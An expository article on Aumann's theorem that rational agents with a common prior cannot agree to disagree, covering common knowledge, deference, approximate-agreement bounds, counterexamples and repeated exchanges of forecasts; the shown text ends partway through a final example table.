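# Agreement and persistent disagreement between rational agents who defer to each other

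## What agreement, deference and rationality mean here

Two people who think each other rational and learn each other's opinions may or may not end up agreeing. The game theorist Robert Aumann asked in 1976 whether such people could "agree to disagree", and economists, philosophers and computer scientists have worked on versions of the question since. More recently, researchers have studied it in AI systems that exchange answers. Most of this work uses the same few terms from probability theory, and an example with two doctors and one patient is enough to introduce them.

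Dr Ames reads a patient's blood test, and Dr Boyd reads the same patient's scan. Neither has seen the other's result. Both know that one in five patients of this kind has the disease, that each test comes back positive for 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones, and that the tests err independently of each other. The numbers for 1,000 such patients are as follows.

| Blood test | Scan | Sick | Healthy | Share sick |
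|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 128 | 32 | 80% |
| positive | negative | 32 | 128 | 20% |
| negative | positive | 32 | 128 | 20% |
| negative | negative | 8 | 512 | 1.5% |

### States, priors and posteriors

Each of the eight counts of sick and healthy patients belongs to one state of the world, meaning a complete description of everything that matters: what the blood test shows, what the scan shows, and whether the patient is sick. An agent's prior is the probability she gives a claim before taking in her evidence, and her posterior is the probability she gives it afterwards. Both doctors start with a prior of 20% for the disease. Suppose the blood test is positive. Ames can then discard the bottom two rows, which leaves 320 patients, 160 of them sick, so her posterior is 50%. Bayes' rule does the same sum in symbols:

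P(disease | positive) = P(positive | disease) × P(disease) / P(positive) = 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.32 = 0.5

The upright bar means "given". The answer depends heavily on the prior, as an example from Bonanno (2015), a game theory textbook, shows. A chronic inflammation of the kidneys affects 4% of men in a certain age group, and 85% of those who have it complain of lower-back pain. Among all men that age, 25% complain of such pain. A man in this group who complains of lower-back pain therefore has a 13.6% chance of having the inflammation. The pain more than triples the probability, but the probability is still low because many men have back pain for other reasons.

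Ames's blood test divides the eight states into four with a positive result and four with a negative one, and she cannot tell the states within each group apart. Such a division is called an information partition, and its groups are called cells. Boyd's partition divides the same eight states by the result of the scan. In this framework, an agent knows a claim when it is true in every state of the cell she is in. Anything she knows in this sense is therefore true, although she can still be certain of a false claim by giving it probability 1.

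The table also serves as a common prior, a single probability distribution that gives each agent's posterior when conditioned on that agent's evidence. Agents with a common prior would hold the same opinions if they had the same information, and Bonanno calls them like-minded. Some sets of opinions can't come from a common prior. Suppose there are three states, a, b and c. One person has narrowed the state down to b or c and thinks them equally likely. A second has narrowed it down to a or b and also thinks them equally likely. A third has narrowed it down to a or c and thinks a three times as likely as c. Each person's opinions are coherent on their own, but any common prior that fits the first two people must make a and c equally likely, which contradicts the third person's opinion.

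In most of this literature, an agent is rational if her probabilities obey the axioms of probability and she updates them by Bayes' rule. She can still be wrong or start from an unreasonable prior. For example, 160 of the 800 healthy patients in the table have a positive blood test, and for each of them a rational Ames moves away from the truth, raising the probability that the patient is ill from 20% to 50%.

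### Knowing what the other knows

Suppose now that the scan is positive too. Boyd's posterior is also 50%, so the doctors agree before they speak. Then they tell each other their posteriors. Ames reasons that a negative scan would have left Boyd at about 6% (40 sick patients out of 680), so the scan must have been positive. Boyd reasons the same way about the blood test. Both now know that both tests were positive (the top row of the table), so learning that they agreed at 50% moves them both to 80%.

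It therefore matters whether and how people know each other's opinions. A fact is mutual knowledge when everyone knows it, even if they don't know that the others know it. It is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with a class of students who all know that the instructor will be late, though each may believe she is the only one who knows. Once a student says it aloud, they all know that everyone knows.

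The same message can create merely shared information or common ground, depending on how it is sent. In an example from Geurts (2024), Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow and then sends Barney the same message separately. These emails are private announcements, so Fred and Barney now share the information without realising it. If she had sent one message to both of them, it would have been a public announcement, and the news would have been common ground between them.

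This distinction can change what people do, as an old puzzle in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. In its simplest version, two diners at a barbecue both have sauce on their faces. Each can see the other's face but not her own, so both already know that at least one face is messy. The cook announces this fact and says he will ring a bell repeatedly until anyone who is messy has wiped her face. Nobody moves at the first ring, but both reach for a napkin at the second. Each has worked out that if her own face were clean, the other would have seen no sauce and would have known at the first ring that she herself was messy. Neither could reason this way before the announcement, because a diner who thinks her own face may be clean cannot assume the other knows that anyone is messy.

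With more people, common knowledge can fail at a higher level of knowledge about what others know. In Bonanno's example, three students wear red hats, and each sees the other two hats but not their own. Everyone knows that not all the hats are white, and everyone knows that everyone knows it. But no student knows that a second student knows that the third knows it, so a public announcement of the fact still gives them new information about what the others know.

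Opinions, like other facts, can be mutual knowledge without being common knowledge. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, gives an example with four equally likely states, 1 to 4, and a claim that is true in states 1 and 4. Agent 1 learns whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}. Agent 2 learns only whether it is 4. If the true state is 2, agent 1 gives the claim probability 1/2 and agent 2 gives it 1/3. Each can work out the other's probability, so both know they disagree. However, agent 2 does not know that agent 1 knows agent 2's probability. Agent 2 cannot rule out state 3, where agent 1 would consider state 4 possible, and in state 4 agent 2 would be certain of the claim. The opinions are therefore not common knowledge, which matters because Aumann proved that agents with a common prior cannot hold different opinions that are common knowledge between them.

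### Deference

Deference, as philosophers of probability use the word, is a matter of conditional probability. The philosopher Gallow, in *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters*, imagines two weather forecasters, Al and Bert. To defer to Al about rain is to satisfy, for every number a that Al might announce,

C(rain | Al's forecast is a) = a

where C stands for one's own probabilities. Given that Al says 70%, one's own probability is 70%. Deference is mutual when two agents stand in this relation to each other.

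Whether Ames defers to Boyd depends on what she conditions on, which is what comes after the bar in the equation. Before she reads the blood test, she defers to him in exactly this sense. Of the 320 patients for whom Boyd would say 50%, half are sick, and of the 680 for whom he would say 6%, about 6% are. Once she has a positive blood test, the equation fails. Her probability is then 80% if Boyd says 50%, and 20% if he says 6%. She still trusts Boyd, but she has evidence that he lacks, and his number cannot reflect it.

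In ordinary talk, "deference" covers several things that the definition excludes, including obedience. A junior doctor who writes the consultant's diagnosis on the chart has obeyed him, whatever she privately believes. Deference concerns only what she believes, and she can defer to the consultant before he has said anything. Deference also has a scope, which orders often lack. A LessWrong post on *local trust* notes that a doctor is an expert on your treatment but not on your choice of career. You can satisfy the equation for the doctor's claims about treatment while ignoring the doctor's views on careers.

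Averaging conditions on two opinions, whereas the deference equation conditions on one. In the philosopher Schwarz's equation for averaging, one's probability for rain is 0.5x + 0.5y, given that one forecaster says x and the other says y. Someone who defers to each of two experts need not average their opinions, even when the experts agree. In the doctors example, Ames and Boyd both say 50%, so every weighted average of their opinions is 50%, but the probability in the table is 80%.

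A listener can think highly of someone without deferring to them. Suppose Al gives rain a probability of 100%. Gallow allows that a sensible listener might remain somewhat less than certain, because expert testimony may never justify certainty. She may admire Al and change her mind a great deal on hearing him, but she does not defer to him when his forecast is 100%.

Some philosophers want a different definition because equations of this general type cause problems when experts are unsure whether they deserve deference, as many are. *Deference Done Better* (2021) proposes that deferring to someone means preferring to make any decision using their opinions instead of one's own. This definition has considerable advantages with such experts, but the conditional-probability version is simpler and causes no problems when agents are sure of their own probabilities, as Ames and Boyd are.

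### Agreeing and being right

An agent is calibrated if the claims to which she gives probability q turn out true in a share q of cases. Ames is calibrated when she uses only the blood test. For example, half of the patients to whom she gives a 50% probability of disease are sick. A lazy colleague who reads no tests and says 20% for everybody is also calibrated, since 200 of the 1,000 patients have the disease. A calibrated doctor is not systematically overconfident or underconfident, but she may have learned little about individual patients. Calibration is a property of an agent's record, whereas deference is an attitude that somebody else takes to her opinions. Ames defers to Boyd if she has no evidence of her own yet and believes that he is calibrated for patients like this one.

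A more demanding standard is the agents' pooled evidence, meaning everything they would know if they shared all their private evidence. With two positive results, the pooled evidence puts the doctors in the top row and supports 80%. They reached 80% by exchanging only numbers, because each could infer the other's test result from the number. Agents often can't infer this much from each other's numbers. In Liang's second case, there are four equally likely states, and the same claim is true in states 1 and 4. This time agent 1 learns whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and agent 2 learns whether it is in {1, 3} or {2, 4}. Whatever the state, both agents say 1/2, so neither learns anything from the other, however often they repeat it. If the true state is 1, their pooled evidence would have proved the claim, because only state 1 is in both {1, 2} and {1, 3}.

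Matching the pooled evidence doesn't guarantee truth either. Bonanno describes two scientists who share a prior of 75% for a hypothesis, run different experiments and email each other their new estimates, 86% and 71%. Each learns something from the other's figure, and they revise their estimates to 78% and 88% respectively. After one more round both are at 78%. Two states remain possible, and the same two would remain if the scientists had exchanged their experimental results instead. But the hypothesis is false, so they ended farther from the truth than they began, even though neither made a mistake.

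Whether the agents converge is therefore a separate question from whether the view they converge on is right, judged against either their pooled evidence or the facts.

Whether agents will agree and whether they will be right are separate questions. Aumann's theorem shows that two people with a common prior must agree if their opinions are common knowledge, but not that they will be right. Agreement is less certain among forecasters who start from different priors. It is also less certain among people who read the same evidence differently, since they may have no private information left to exchange. If two advisers each treat the other as an expert, deference has to bring their opinions together. Two people can also agree and be confidently wrong. The same can happen to people and language models that see earlier choices before making their own, because many matching answers may contain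 very little independent evidence. It is easier to test whether AI systems are right, as an experimenter can often check the answer. Two agents that each see part of a maze must pool what they know to solve it. Three agents that discuss a question and vote again may persuade each other of the right answer or the wrong one. When language models grade one another's answers, a grade they agree on still has to be checked against the quality of the work.

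## Two people whose opinions are common knowledge

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for a claim are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal, even if the two have seen quite different evidence. He published the result "with some diffidence" because the mathematics is trivial once the framework is in place.

### Why the opinions must match

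To show what is common knowledge between two agents, Liang draws their partitions one above the other and puts an ant on the true state. The ant can walk to any state in the same cell, and it can cross from one partition to the other without changing state. The states it can reach form the smallest event that is common knowledge.

Suppose there are six states. Agent 1's partition has the cells {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5} and {6}, and agent 2's has {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5} and {6}. Starting from state 1, we can move to 3 within a cell of agent 1's partition, then to 4 within a cell of agent 2's, then to 5 within a cell of agent 1's, but no sequence of such moves reaches 6. In state 1 it is therefore common knowledge that the state is not 6. Both agents also know that the state is not 5, but this is not common knowledge. Agent 1 can't rule out state 3, where agent 2 couldn't rule out state 4, where agent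 1 couldn't rule out state 5. So agent 1 does not know that agent 2 knows that agent 1 knows that the state is not 5.

Let R denote the set of states the ant can reach. The ant can reach every state in any cell it enters, so R consists of whole cells of agent 1's partition, and also of whole cells of agent 2's. In the example, R is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, which agent 1 divides into two cells and agent 2 divides into three.

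Now suppose it is common knowledge that agent 1's posterior for some claim is q₁. Her posterior must then be q₁ in every one of her cells in R, because otherwise the ant could reach a state where she held a different opinion. In each of these cells,

P(claim and cell) = q₁ × P(cell)

Adding up these equations for all her cells in R gives

P(claim and R) = q₁ × P(R)

so q₁ is P(claim | R), the probability of the claim given R. If agent 2's posterior q₂ is also common knowledge, the same sum over his cells shows that q₂ is P(claim | R) too. The two posteriors are therefore equal.

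Suppose R contains 12 equally likely states, which Dr Ames's evidence divides into cells of three, three and six. If she gives the claim probability 1/3 in every cell, it must be true in 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 of the 12 states. Dr Boyd's evidence divides the same states into two cells of six. If he gives the claim the same probability in both cells, that probability must be 4/12 = 1/3, which equals Ames's.

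The common prior matters because agents with different priors could weight the states differently and so get different averages over the same set R.

The proof also shows that the agents' shared posterior is what an outsider with the same prior would believe if she knew only R, which is all that is common knowledge between them. Their private evidence, taken together, may support a different posterior. In the earlier example where both agents say 1/2 whatever the state, R contains all four states and the claim is true in two of them. The agents could have settled the question by pooling their evidence.

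The ant's route makes sense only if each agent knows how the other's partition divides the states. Aumann argues that we can assume this without loss of generality, because a full description of a state includes how each person gets information in it. In Liang's two-state example, agent 1 knows which state is true but isn't sure whether agent 2 has learned this too or has learned nothing. We can represent this doubt by splitting each state into two versions, one where agent 2 has learned the truth and one where he hasn't. Agent 1 cannot tell the two versions apart, so her doubt about agent 2's information becomes ordinary uncertainty about the state.

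### Knowing each other's opinions is not enough

Aumann shows that mutual knowledge is too weak for the theorem, using the same partitions as the earlier four-state example, in which the agents knew each other's posteriors of 1/2 and 1/3. Those posteriors were not common knowledge because the ant can get from state 2, the true state, to state 4, where agent 2 would be certain of the claim.

The averages from the proof still match in this example. Agent 2's posterior is 1/3 in three of the states and 1 in the fourth, which averages to 1/2, and agent 1's posterior is 1/2 everywhere. Agent 2's posterior can be below agent 1's in state 2 only because it is above hers in another state the ant can reach.

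Adding any finite number of levels of knowledge does not force agreement either. Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, considered people with different priors who agree only about which states are possible. He proved that for any finite number of levels, some model with a common prior contains people with the same beliefs, the same beliefs about each other's beliefs, and so on up to that level. Two people with a common prior could therefore give the same event probabilities of 10% and 90%, and know this about each other to a thousand levels.

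People can reach every level of common knowledge at once by learning something together in the open. According to Aumann, two people who trust each other make their posteriors common knowledge by telling them to each other. But hearing the other's posterior may change one's own, so the two may have to exchange opinions several times before they agree.

### When common knowledge is only approximate

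Real people may never be certain what others think. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, allowed for this by replacing knowledge with high probability at every level of common knowledge. A claim is common p-belief if everyone gives it probability at least p, everyone gives probability at least p to everyone doing so, and so on without end. Monderer and Samet proved that if two people with a common prior have posteriors that are common p-belief, the posteriors differ by at most 2(1 − p), which is 10 percentage points when p is 0.95. Neeman (1996), in *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs*, halved the bound to 1 − p, or 5 points for the same p.

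Neeman's proof resembles Aumann's. Under full common knowledge, both agents have the same set R, made up of whole cells of each agent's partition. Under common p-belief, each agent has her own set, R₁ or R₂, and the overlap makes up at least a share p of each. Agent 1's posterior is the probability of the claim given R₁, and agent 2's is its probability given R₂. Let m be the probability of the claim given the overlap. Agent 1's posterior is at least pm, which it equals if the overlap is exactly a share p of R₁ and the claim is false everywhere else in R₁. It is at most pm + (1 − p), which it equals if the overlap is the same share and the claim is true everywhere else in R₁. The same limits apply to agent 2, so both posteriors lie in the same interval of width 1 − p.

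A three-state example shows that no smaller bound would work. Suppose states 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities 1/11, 9/11 and 1/11. Agent 1 can't tell state 1 from state 2, agent 2 can't tell state 2 from state 3, and the claim is true in states 1 and 2. In state 2, agent 1 is certain of the claim and agent 2 gives it probability 90%. They hold these two opinions only in state 2, and when they do, each gives state 2 probability 90%. Their opinions are therefore common 0.9-belief, and they differ by 10 percentage points, the most the bound allows.

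Learning more can destroy common p-belief. *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris 1999) gives an example in which the state is a whole number. The probability of 0 is 1%, and each later number is slightly less likely than the one before. If neither agent learns anything, it is common 0.99-belief that the number is not 0. Now suppose agent 1 learns which of the groups {0}, {1, 2}, {3, 4} and so on contains the number, and agent 2 learns which of {0, 1}, {2, 3} and so on contains it. If the number is 1, agent 2 thinks 0 is slightly more likely than 1. If the number is 2, agent 1 thinks 1 is slightly more likely than 2, and so thinks agent 2 probably considers 0 more likely than 1. The same reasoning continues through all the numbers. Even if the number is a million, it is no longer common p-belief that it isn't 0, for any p of 1/2 or more.

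This loss does not affect the limit on disagreement. Morris's proof of the 2(1 − p) bound requires only that the opinions would be common p-belief if the agents ignored some of their information. In the example, ignoring everything they had learned would restore common 0.99-belief.

Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, use two numbers, δ and ε, to measure how far a situation falls short of common knowledge. A statement A about the agents' opinions is (δ, ε)-common knowledge on an event B if two conditions hold. First, each agent has some event she can recognise exactly that differs from B only in states whose total probability is at most δ times the probability of B. Second, A is false in at most a share ε of B. When δ and ε are both zero, this is ordinary common knowledge.

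For example, suppose B covers 500 of 1,000 equally likely cases. Each agent can pick out a group of cases that differs from B by 10 cases, counting extra and missing cases, so δ is 10/500, or 0.02. In 5 of B's 500 cases, the agents' opinions are not as A describes, so ε is 0.01.

Theorem 3.12 of the paper allows A to describe ranges of opinion. Let A be the event that agent 1's posterior for a claim lies between a₁ and b₁, and agent 2's lies between a₂ and b₂. If A is (δ, ε)-common knowledge on some event with positive probability, and 3δ + 2ε ≤ 1, then there is a number q₁ in the first range and a number q₂ in the second such that

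|q₁ − q₂| ≤ (2δ + ε) / (1 + δ) ≤ 2(δ + ε)

If each range is a single number, q₁ and q₂ are the posteriors themselves. In the example with 1,000 cases, they can differ by at most 0.05/1.02, or 4.9 percentage points. The table gives the tighter of the two bounds for this example and some other values.

| δ | ε | Largest possible difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 points |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 4.9 points |
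| 0.05 | 0.05 | 14.3 points |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 27.3 points |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 50 points |

In the last row, 3δ + 2ε equals 1, which is the limit of the condition, and the bound is 50 points for every pair of δ and ε at that limit.

When A gives a range for each person's opinion, the theorem limits the gap between the ranges. With δ at 0.02 and ε at 0.01, one doctor's range could not be 60% to 65% while the other's was 72% to 75%, because the 7-point gap exceeds the limit of 4.9. With exact common knowledge, the ranges would have to overlap. Ranges are useful because people seldom know each other's opinions exactly. They also help when evidence is a continuous measurement, since any exact posterior then typically has probability zero.

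The theorem holds in any probability space, while the earlier results covered only countable ones, but its bound can be less precise. In Neeman's three-state example, taking B to be state 2 gives a δ of 1/9 and an ε of 0. The new bound is then 20 points, twice the actual difference. Both approaches show that Aumann's conclusion does not require perfect common knowledge. People who are nearly certain of each other's opinions at every level can disagree only slightly, whereas Lipman's result allows large disagreements between people who are fully certain only up to some level.

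### Common priors without agreement

Some people have used Aumann's theorem to argue against common priors. Scientists who have debated a theory for decades, or jurors at the end of a long trial, seem to know each other's opinions as well as anyone could. They often still disagree, without seeming irrational. If the theorem is right, the argument goes, rational people must sometimes have different priors.

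Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, replies that the theorem rests on four assumptions that its usual statement leaves out:

- The agents have common knowledge of which prior they share.
- They have common knowledge that each of them updates by conditioning that prior on her evidence.
- They have common knowledge that anyone who knows something also knows that she knows it.
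- They have common knowledge that nobody's evidence is ever false.

He then constructs six examples in which one of these assumptions fails and the agents disagree, even though their opinions are common knowledge. In five of the six, the agents can share a prior, update correctly and have only true evidence in the actual state. The disagreement comes from other states that they cannot rule out, or that they think the other agent cannot rule out.

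#### Doubts about the prior

In Lederman's first example, the state is a number from 1 to 6. Evens learns whether it is in {1, 2}, {3, 4} or {5, 6}, and Odds learns whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5, 6}. Evens always has a prior that makes the six numbers equally likely. Odds has the same prior if the number is 1, 2 or 3, but if it is 4, 5 or 6, Odds has a prior that makes 5 four times as likely as each other number.

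Evens always gives probability 1/2 to the number being even. Odds always gives it 1/3, because 2 is one of three equally likely numbers in the low group, while 4 and 6 together have a third of the probability in the high group. Neither opinion depends on the state, so both are common knowledge. If the number is 1, they have the same prior and have updated correctly, but they still disagree. If Odds had kept the equal prior throughout, he would have given 2/3 in the high group. His average across the two groups would then have matched Evens's 1/2, and his opinion would not have been common knowledge.

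A defender of the theorem can object that Evens and Odds don't have common knowledge that they share a prior. Lederman's second pair, Leo and Ulrich, do have this common knowledge. They share a prior in all seven states of their example, but the prior in states 1 to 4 differs from the one in states 5 to 7. In every state, Leo's posterior for a certain claim is 2/3 and Ulrich's is 1/2. Lederman can extend the example to give them any finite number of levels of mutual knowledge of which prior they share, and they still disagree.

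The defender might then argue that rational people could work out the correct prior by pure thought, so they would all know what it is. Lederman objects that the correct prior might depend on physical facts that nobody can discover by thought alone. Even if it didn't, a rational person can be unsure of things that pure thought could in principle settle, such as unproved mathematical conjectures.

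A stronger defence relies on the definition of a common prior as a single distribution that gives every agent's posterior in every state. Aumann treated doubts about people's information as part of the state, and a defender can treat doubts about their priors in the same way. No single distribution over the six numbers gives the opinions of both Evens and Odds, because if one did, the theorem would imply that they agree. The same is true of Leo and Ulrich. In this sense neither pair has a common prior, so neither is a counterexample to the theorem.

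This defence succeeds, but it makes a common prior harder to justify. The usual justification is that rational people with the same evidence should have the same opinions. As Lederman points out, that supports the claim that they share a prior, but not the claim that they all know which prior it is.

#### Doubts about reasoning

In the third example, Arnheim and Diotima both know that they start with six equally likely states. Arnheim learns whether the state is in {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5, 6}, and Diotima learns whether it is in {1, 2} or {3, 4, 5, 6}. If she learns that it is in {3, 4, 5, 6}, Diotima updates badly, giving probability 1/2 to state 6 and 1/6 to each of the others. Arnheim therefore always gives probability 1/3 to the claim that the state is 1 or 6, and Diotima always gives it 1/2. If the state is 1, both have reasoned perfectly, but Arnheim can't rule out state 3, where Diotima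 would have made a mistake.

The defender can easily reply that the example cannot arise if the agents have common knowledge that they are both rational, and Lederman accepts this. Real people may find that condition hard to meet. Aumann himself remarked that people who respect each other's acumen may still suspect each other of systematic biases.

The fourth example concerns the limits of perception. An experimenter rolls an eight-sided die to choose which rectangle to show Clarisse from a distance. She can't tell two rectangles apart if their heights and widths each differ by less than 0.6 cm. Six faces stand for rectangles measuring 10 × 10, 10 × 11, 10.5 × 10.5, 11 × 10.5, 11.5 × 10 and 11.5 × 11 cm. The other two stand for the 10 × 10 and 10.5 × 10.5 rectangles again, but with a card telling Clarisse that the rectangle is one of those two. Walter knows the set-up but sees nothing.

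Walter gives probability 5/8 to the claim that the rectangle is neither 10.5 × 10.5 nor 11 × 10.5, because the claim is true for five of the eight faces. Clarisse gives it 1/2 whatever she sees. For instance, if she sees the 10 × 10 rectangle without a card, she can't rule out 10.5 × 10.5. If she sees the 10.5 × 10.5 rectangle without a card, she can't rule out three others, and the claim is true for two of the four possibilities.

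Aumann's proof fails here because Clarisse's possibilities overlap and so do not divide the states into separate cells. Adding them up would count the 10.5 × 10.5 rectangle several times. Clarisse can also know things without knowing that she knows them. When she sees the 10 × 10 rectangle without a card, she knows that it isn't 11 × 10.5. But for all she knows it is 10.5 × 10.5, and if it were, she wouldn't know that it isn't 11 × 10.5.

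A defender can deny that knowledge works this way, and Lederman admits that the idea is controversial. But Clarisse's knowledge needn't fail in the actual state of the example. She sees the card and knows exactly what she knows, yet she and Walter still disagree because he can't rule out the other faces. He might also simply be unsure whether human knowledge has such gaps.

#### Doubts about the evidence

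The last two examples have only two states, α and β, both with positive prior probability. Whichever state is true, Yes becomes certain of β and No becomes certain of α, so one of them is always wrong. Lederman's more persuasive example pairs Yes with Maybe, who learns nothing and stays unsure. If the state is β, neither has a false belief. They disagree because Maybe thinks Yes could be mistaken, which is an ordinary reason to disagree.

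The philosopher John Collins has argued that rational people could not be in this position, using a principle called Reflection, which roughly requires someone who is certain what she will believe later to believe it now. Yes can foresee that she will become certain of β, so she should have been certain of it from the start. Lederman replies that Reflection is plausible only for people who are sure that their future evidence will be true, and Yes is not sure of this. Assuming that evidence is always true, as Aumann's framework does, would save the theorem but limit it to people who have no doubts about each other's evidence.

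#### What a defender can say about real disagreements

Lederman's examples show that real disagreements need not come from different priors, because people may instead have doubts about each other's priors, reasoning or evidence. The examples do not show an error in Aumann's proof.

A defender of applying the theorem to the scientists and jurors has two other options. One is to call them irrational, but Lederman objects that if people who try so hard to weigh the evidence aren't rational, it is unclear who is. The other is to deny that their opinions are common knowledge. Lederman thinks this more promising, but sets it aside because many researchers believe that common knowledge is widespread. The defender would also have to deny that their opinions are close to common knowledge. If two jurors meet all of Aumann's other assumptions but differ by 30 percentage points on the probability that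 the defendant is guilty, Neeman's bound implies that their opinions cannot be common p-belief for any p above 0.7, so slight doubt about each other's opinions would not be enough to explain the disagreement.

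## Two forecasters who start apart and exchange forecasts

Before two forecasters talk, each may have evidence the other lacks, so their forecasts can be far apart even if they share a prior. Aumann's theorem does not yet apply, because neither knows the other's forecast. But a common prior limits how often they can start far apart, and guarantees they will agree if they exchange forecasts for long enough.

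### How far apart they can start

Suppose a house has one water pipe in the kitchen and another in the bathroom. Of every 11 such houses, one has a leak in the kitchen, one has a leak in the bathroom, and nine have no leak. Kay inspects the kitchen pipe, Ben inspects the bathroom pipe, and each gives a probability that the house has a leak. If Kay finds a leak, she says 100%. Ben has found none, and one in ten houses without a bathroom leak has a kitchen leak, so he says 10%. When the leak is in the bathroom, Ben says 100% and Kay says 10%. Their forecasts therefore differ by 90 percentage points in two houses out of 11, or about 18% of the time.

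No two forecasters with a common prior can differ by that much more often. Let d be the amount by which the gap falls short of 1, so that a gap of 0.9 means d = 0.1. For any d below 1/2,

P(forecasts differ by at least 1 − d) ≤ 2d / (1 + d)

Burdzy and Pitman (2019), in *Bounds on the Probability of Radically Different Opinions*, stated this bound and proved it for forecasters who, like Kay and Ben, each have only two possible forecasts. Burdzy and Pal (2019), in *Contradictory Predictions*, proved it in general. Their long proof simplifies an arbitrary example step by step until each forecaster has only two possible forecasts. Cichomski and Osękowski (2022), in *Contradictory predictions with multiple agents*, found a different proof that also covers larger groups. With n forecasters, the probability that at least two of them differ by 1 − d or more is at most nd/(1 + d), or 100% if that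 is smaller.

| Gap of at least | Highest probability, two forecasters | Highest probability, three forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 99 points | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| 95 points | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| 90 points | 18.2% | 27.3% |
| 80 points | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| 60 points | 57.1% | 85.7% |
| 50 points | 100% | 100% |

A much shorter argument, which Burdzy and Pal credit to Pitman, gives a limit of 2d, or 20% for a gap of 90 points. If two forecasts differ by that much, one is at most 10% and the other is at least 90%. One forecaster must then be badly wrong, meaning that she gave 10% or less to a true claim or 90% or more to a false one. A calibrated forecaster is badly wrong in at most 10% of the cases where she gives such an extreme forecast, and so at most 10% of the time overall. The two forecasts can therefore differ this much at most 20% of the time.

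Kay and Ben fall slightly short of 20% because neither gives a low forecast in every house. Kay says 10% in ten of the 11 houses and is wrong in one of them. In the other house, she has found the leak and Ben is wrong.

If Ben has seen how a fair coin landed and Kay hasn't, she gives heads a probability of 50% and he gives it either 0% or 100%, so they always differ by exactly 50 points. Burdzy and Pitman show that two forecasters with a common prior can't differ by more than 50 points on average.

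We can imagine a broker trading with the forecasters to see why a common prior rules out frequent large gaps. She buys and sells tickets that pay $1 if the claim is true, trading with each forecaster at that forecaster's own probability. Each forecaster therefore expects to break even. If they share a prior, both break even on average under that prior, so the broker can't expect a profit either. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues proved the converse in *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (2020). If no trading scheme of this type would give the broker an expected profit, some common prior and some evidence could have produced the forecasts.

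Suppose the broker buys a ticket from anyone who says 10% and sells one to anyone who says 100%. In each of the two houses with a leak, she buys for 10 cents and sells for $1, making 90 cents. In each of the nine houses without a leak, she buys two worthless tickets and loses 20 cents. Over the 11 houses she gains $1.80 and loses $1.80, so she breaks even. If Kay and Ben gave the same forecasts but contradicted each other more often, she would make money, so they could not have a common prior.

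Kay and Ben can start 90 points apart, but they agree after exchanging forecasts once, because each can tell from the other's forecast what the other saw. If Kay says 100%, Ben knows that she has found a leak, and he moves from 10% to 100%. If both say 10%, each learns that the other's pipe is dry, and both drop to 0%.

### A conversation in which nobody seems to learn anything

When the same forecast can come from different evidence, forecasters may need several exchanges to reach agreement. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) studies conversations in which two people repeatedly announce their probabilities, each taking account of everything the other has said. Liang gives an example with nine equally likely states, 1 to 9, and a claim that is true in states 3 and 4. Bob learns whether the state is in {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} or {7, 8, 9}. Carly learns whether it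 is in {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} or {9}. The true state is 1.

If they take turns and Bob starts, the conversation goes as follows. The last column lists the states that remain possible for an outsider who hears only the announcements.

| Speaker | Probability announced | What the speaker would have said otherwise | States left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 1/3 | 0 in states 7, 8 and 9 | 1 to 6 |
| Carly | 1/2 | 0 in states 5 and 6 | 1 to 4 |
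| Bob | 1/3 | 1 in state 4 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Carly | 1/3 | the same in every state left | 1, 2 and 3 |

Bob never changes his forecast, but Carly changes hers when he repeats his. She learned nothing from his first announcement because she already knew that the state was 1, 2, 3 or 4, and Bob would say 1/3 in any of those states. Bob learned nothing from her announcement of 1/2 because he already knew that the state was 1, 2 or 3 and that she would say 1/2 in each.

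But Carly did not know that Bob had learned nothing from her. For all she knew, the state was 4 and Bob had narrowed it down to 4, 5 or 6. In that case, her forecast of 1/2 would have ruled out 5 and 6, and he would have become certain of the claim. When he repeated 1/3, she could rule out state 4. She learned from his unchanged forecast because he had just had a chance to change it, much as each diner in the barbecue puzzle learned something when the other did not move at the first ring.

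In Liang's version, they announce their probabilities simultaneously. They announce 1/3 and 1/2 in each of the first two rounds, so they seem to have reached a stalemate, but Carly moves to 1/3 in the third round.

If the number of states is finite, the process always ends in agreement. Announcements can rule out only finitely many states, so eventually both people will speak in succession without ruling any out. At that point Bob's forecast would be the same in every remaining state, and so would Carly's. Their forecasts are therefore common knowledge, and Aumann's theorem implies that they are equal. Each announcement that rules out a state eliminates at least one whole cell of the speaker's partition, so the number of cells limits the length of the conversation. Liang gives the limit as fewer than n₁ + n₂ steps, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cells in the two partitions. For Bob and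 Carly, this means fewer than six steps.

### Agreement that does not last

People can also agree for several rounds and then change their minds together. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) construct an example where two people both say 25% twice and then both move to 75%. The table shows this example, rescaled to 176 equally likely cases. Paula learns the row, Quentin learns the column, and the true case is in row 1, column 1.

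| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 9 true, 3 false | none | 24 false | none | none |
| Row 2 | none | 3 true | 9 false | none | none |
| Row 3 | 24 false | 8 true | none | none | none |
| Row 4 | none | none | 12 true | none | 36 false |
| Row 5 | none | 33 false | 3 false | 12 true | none |

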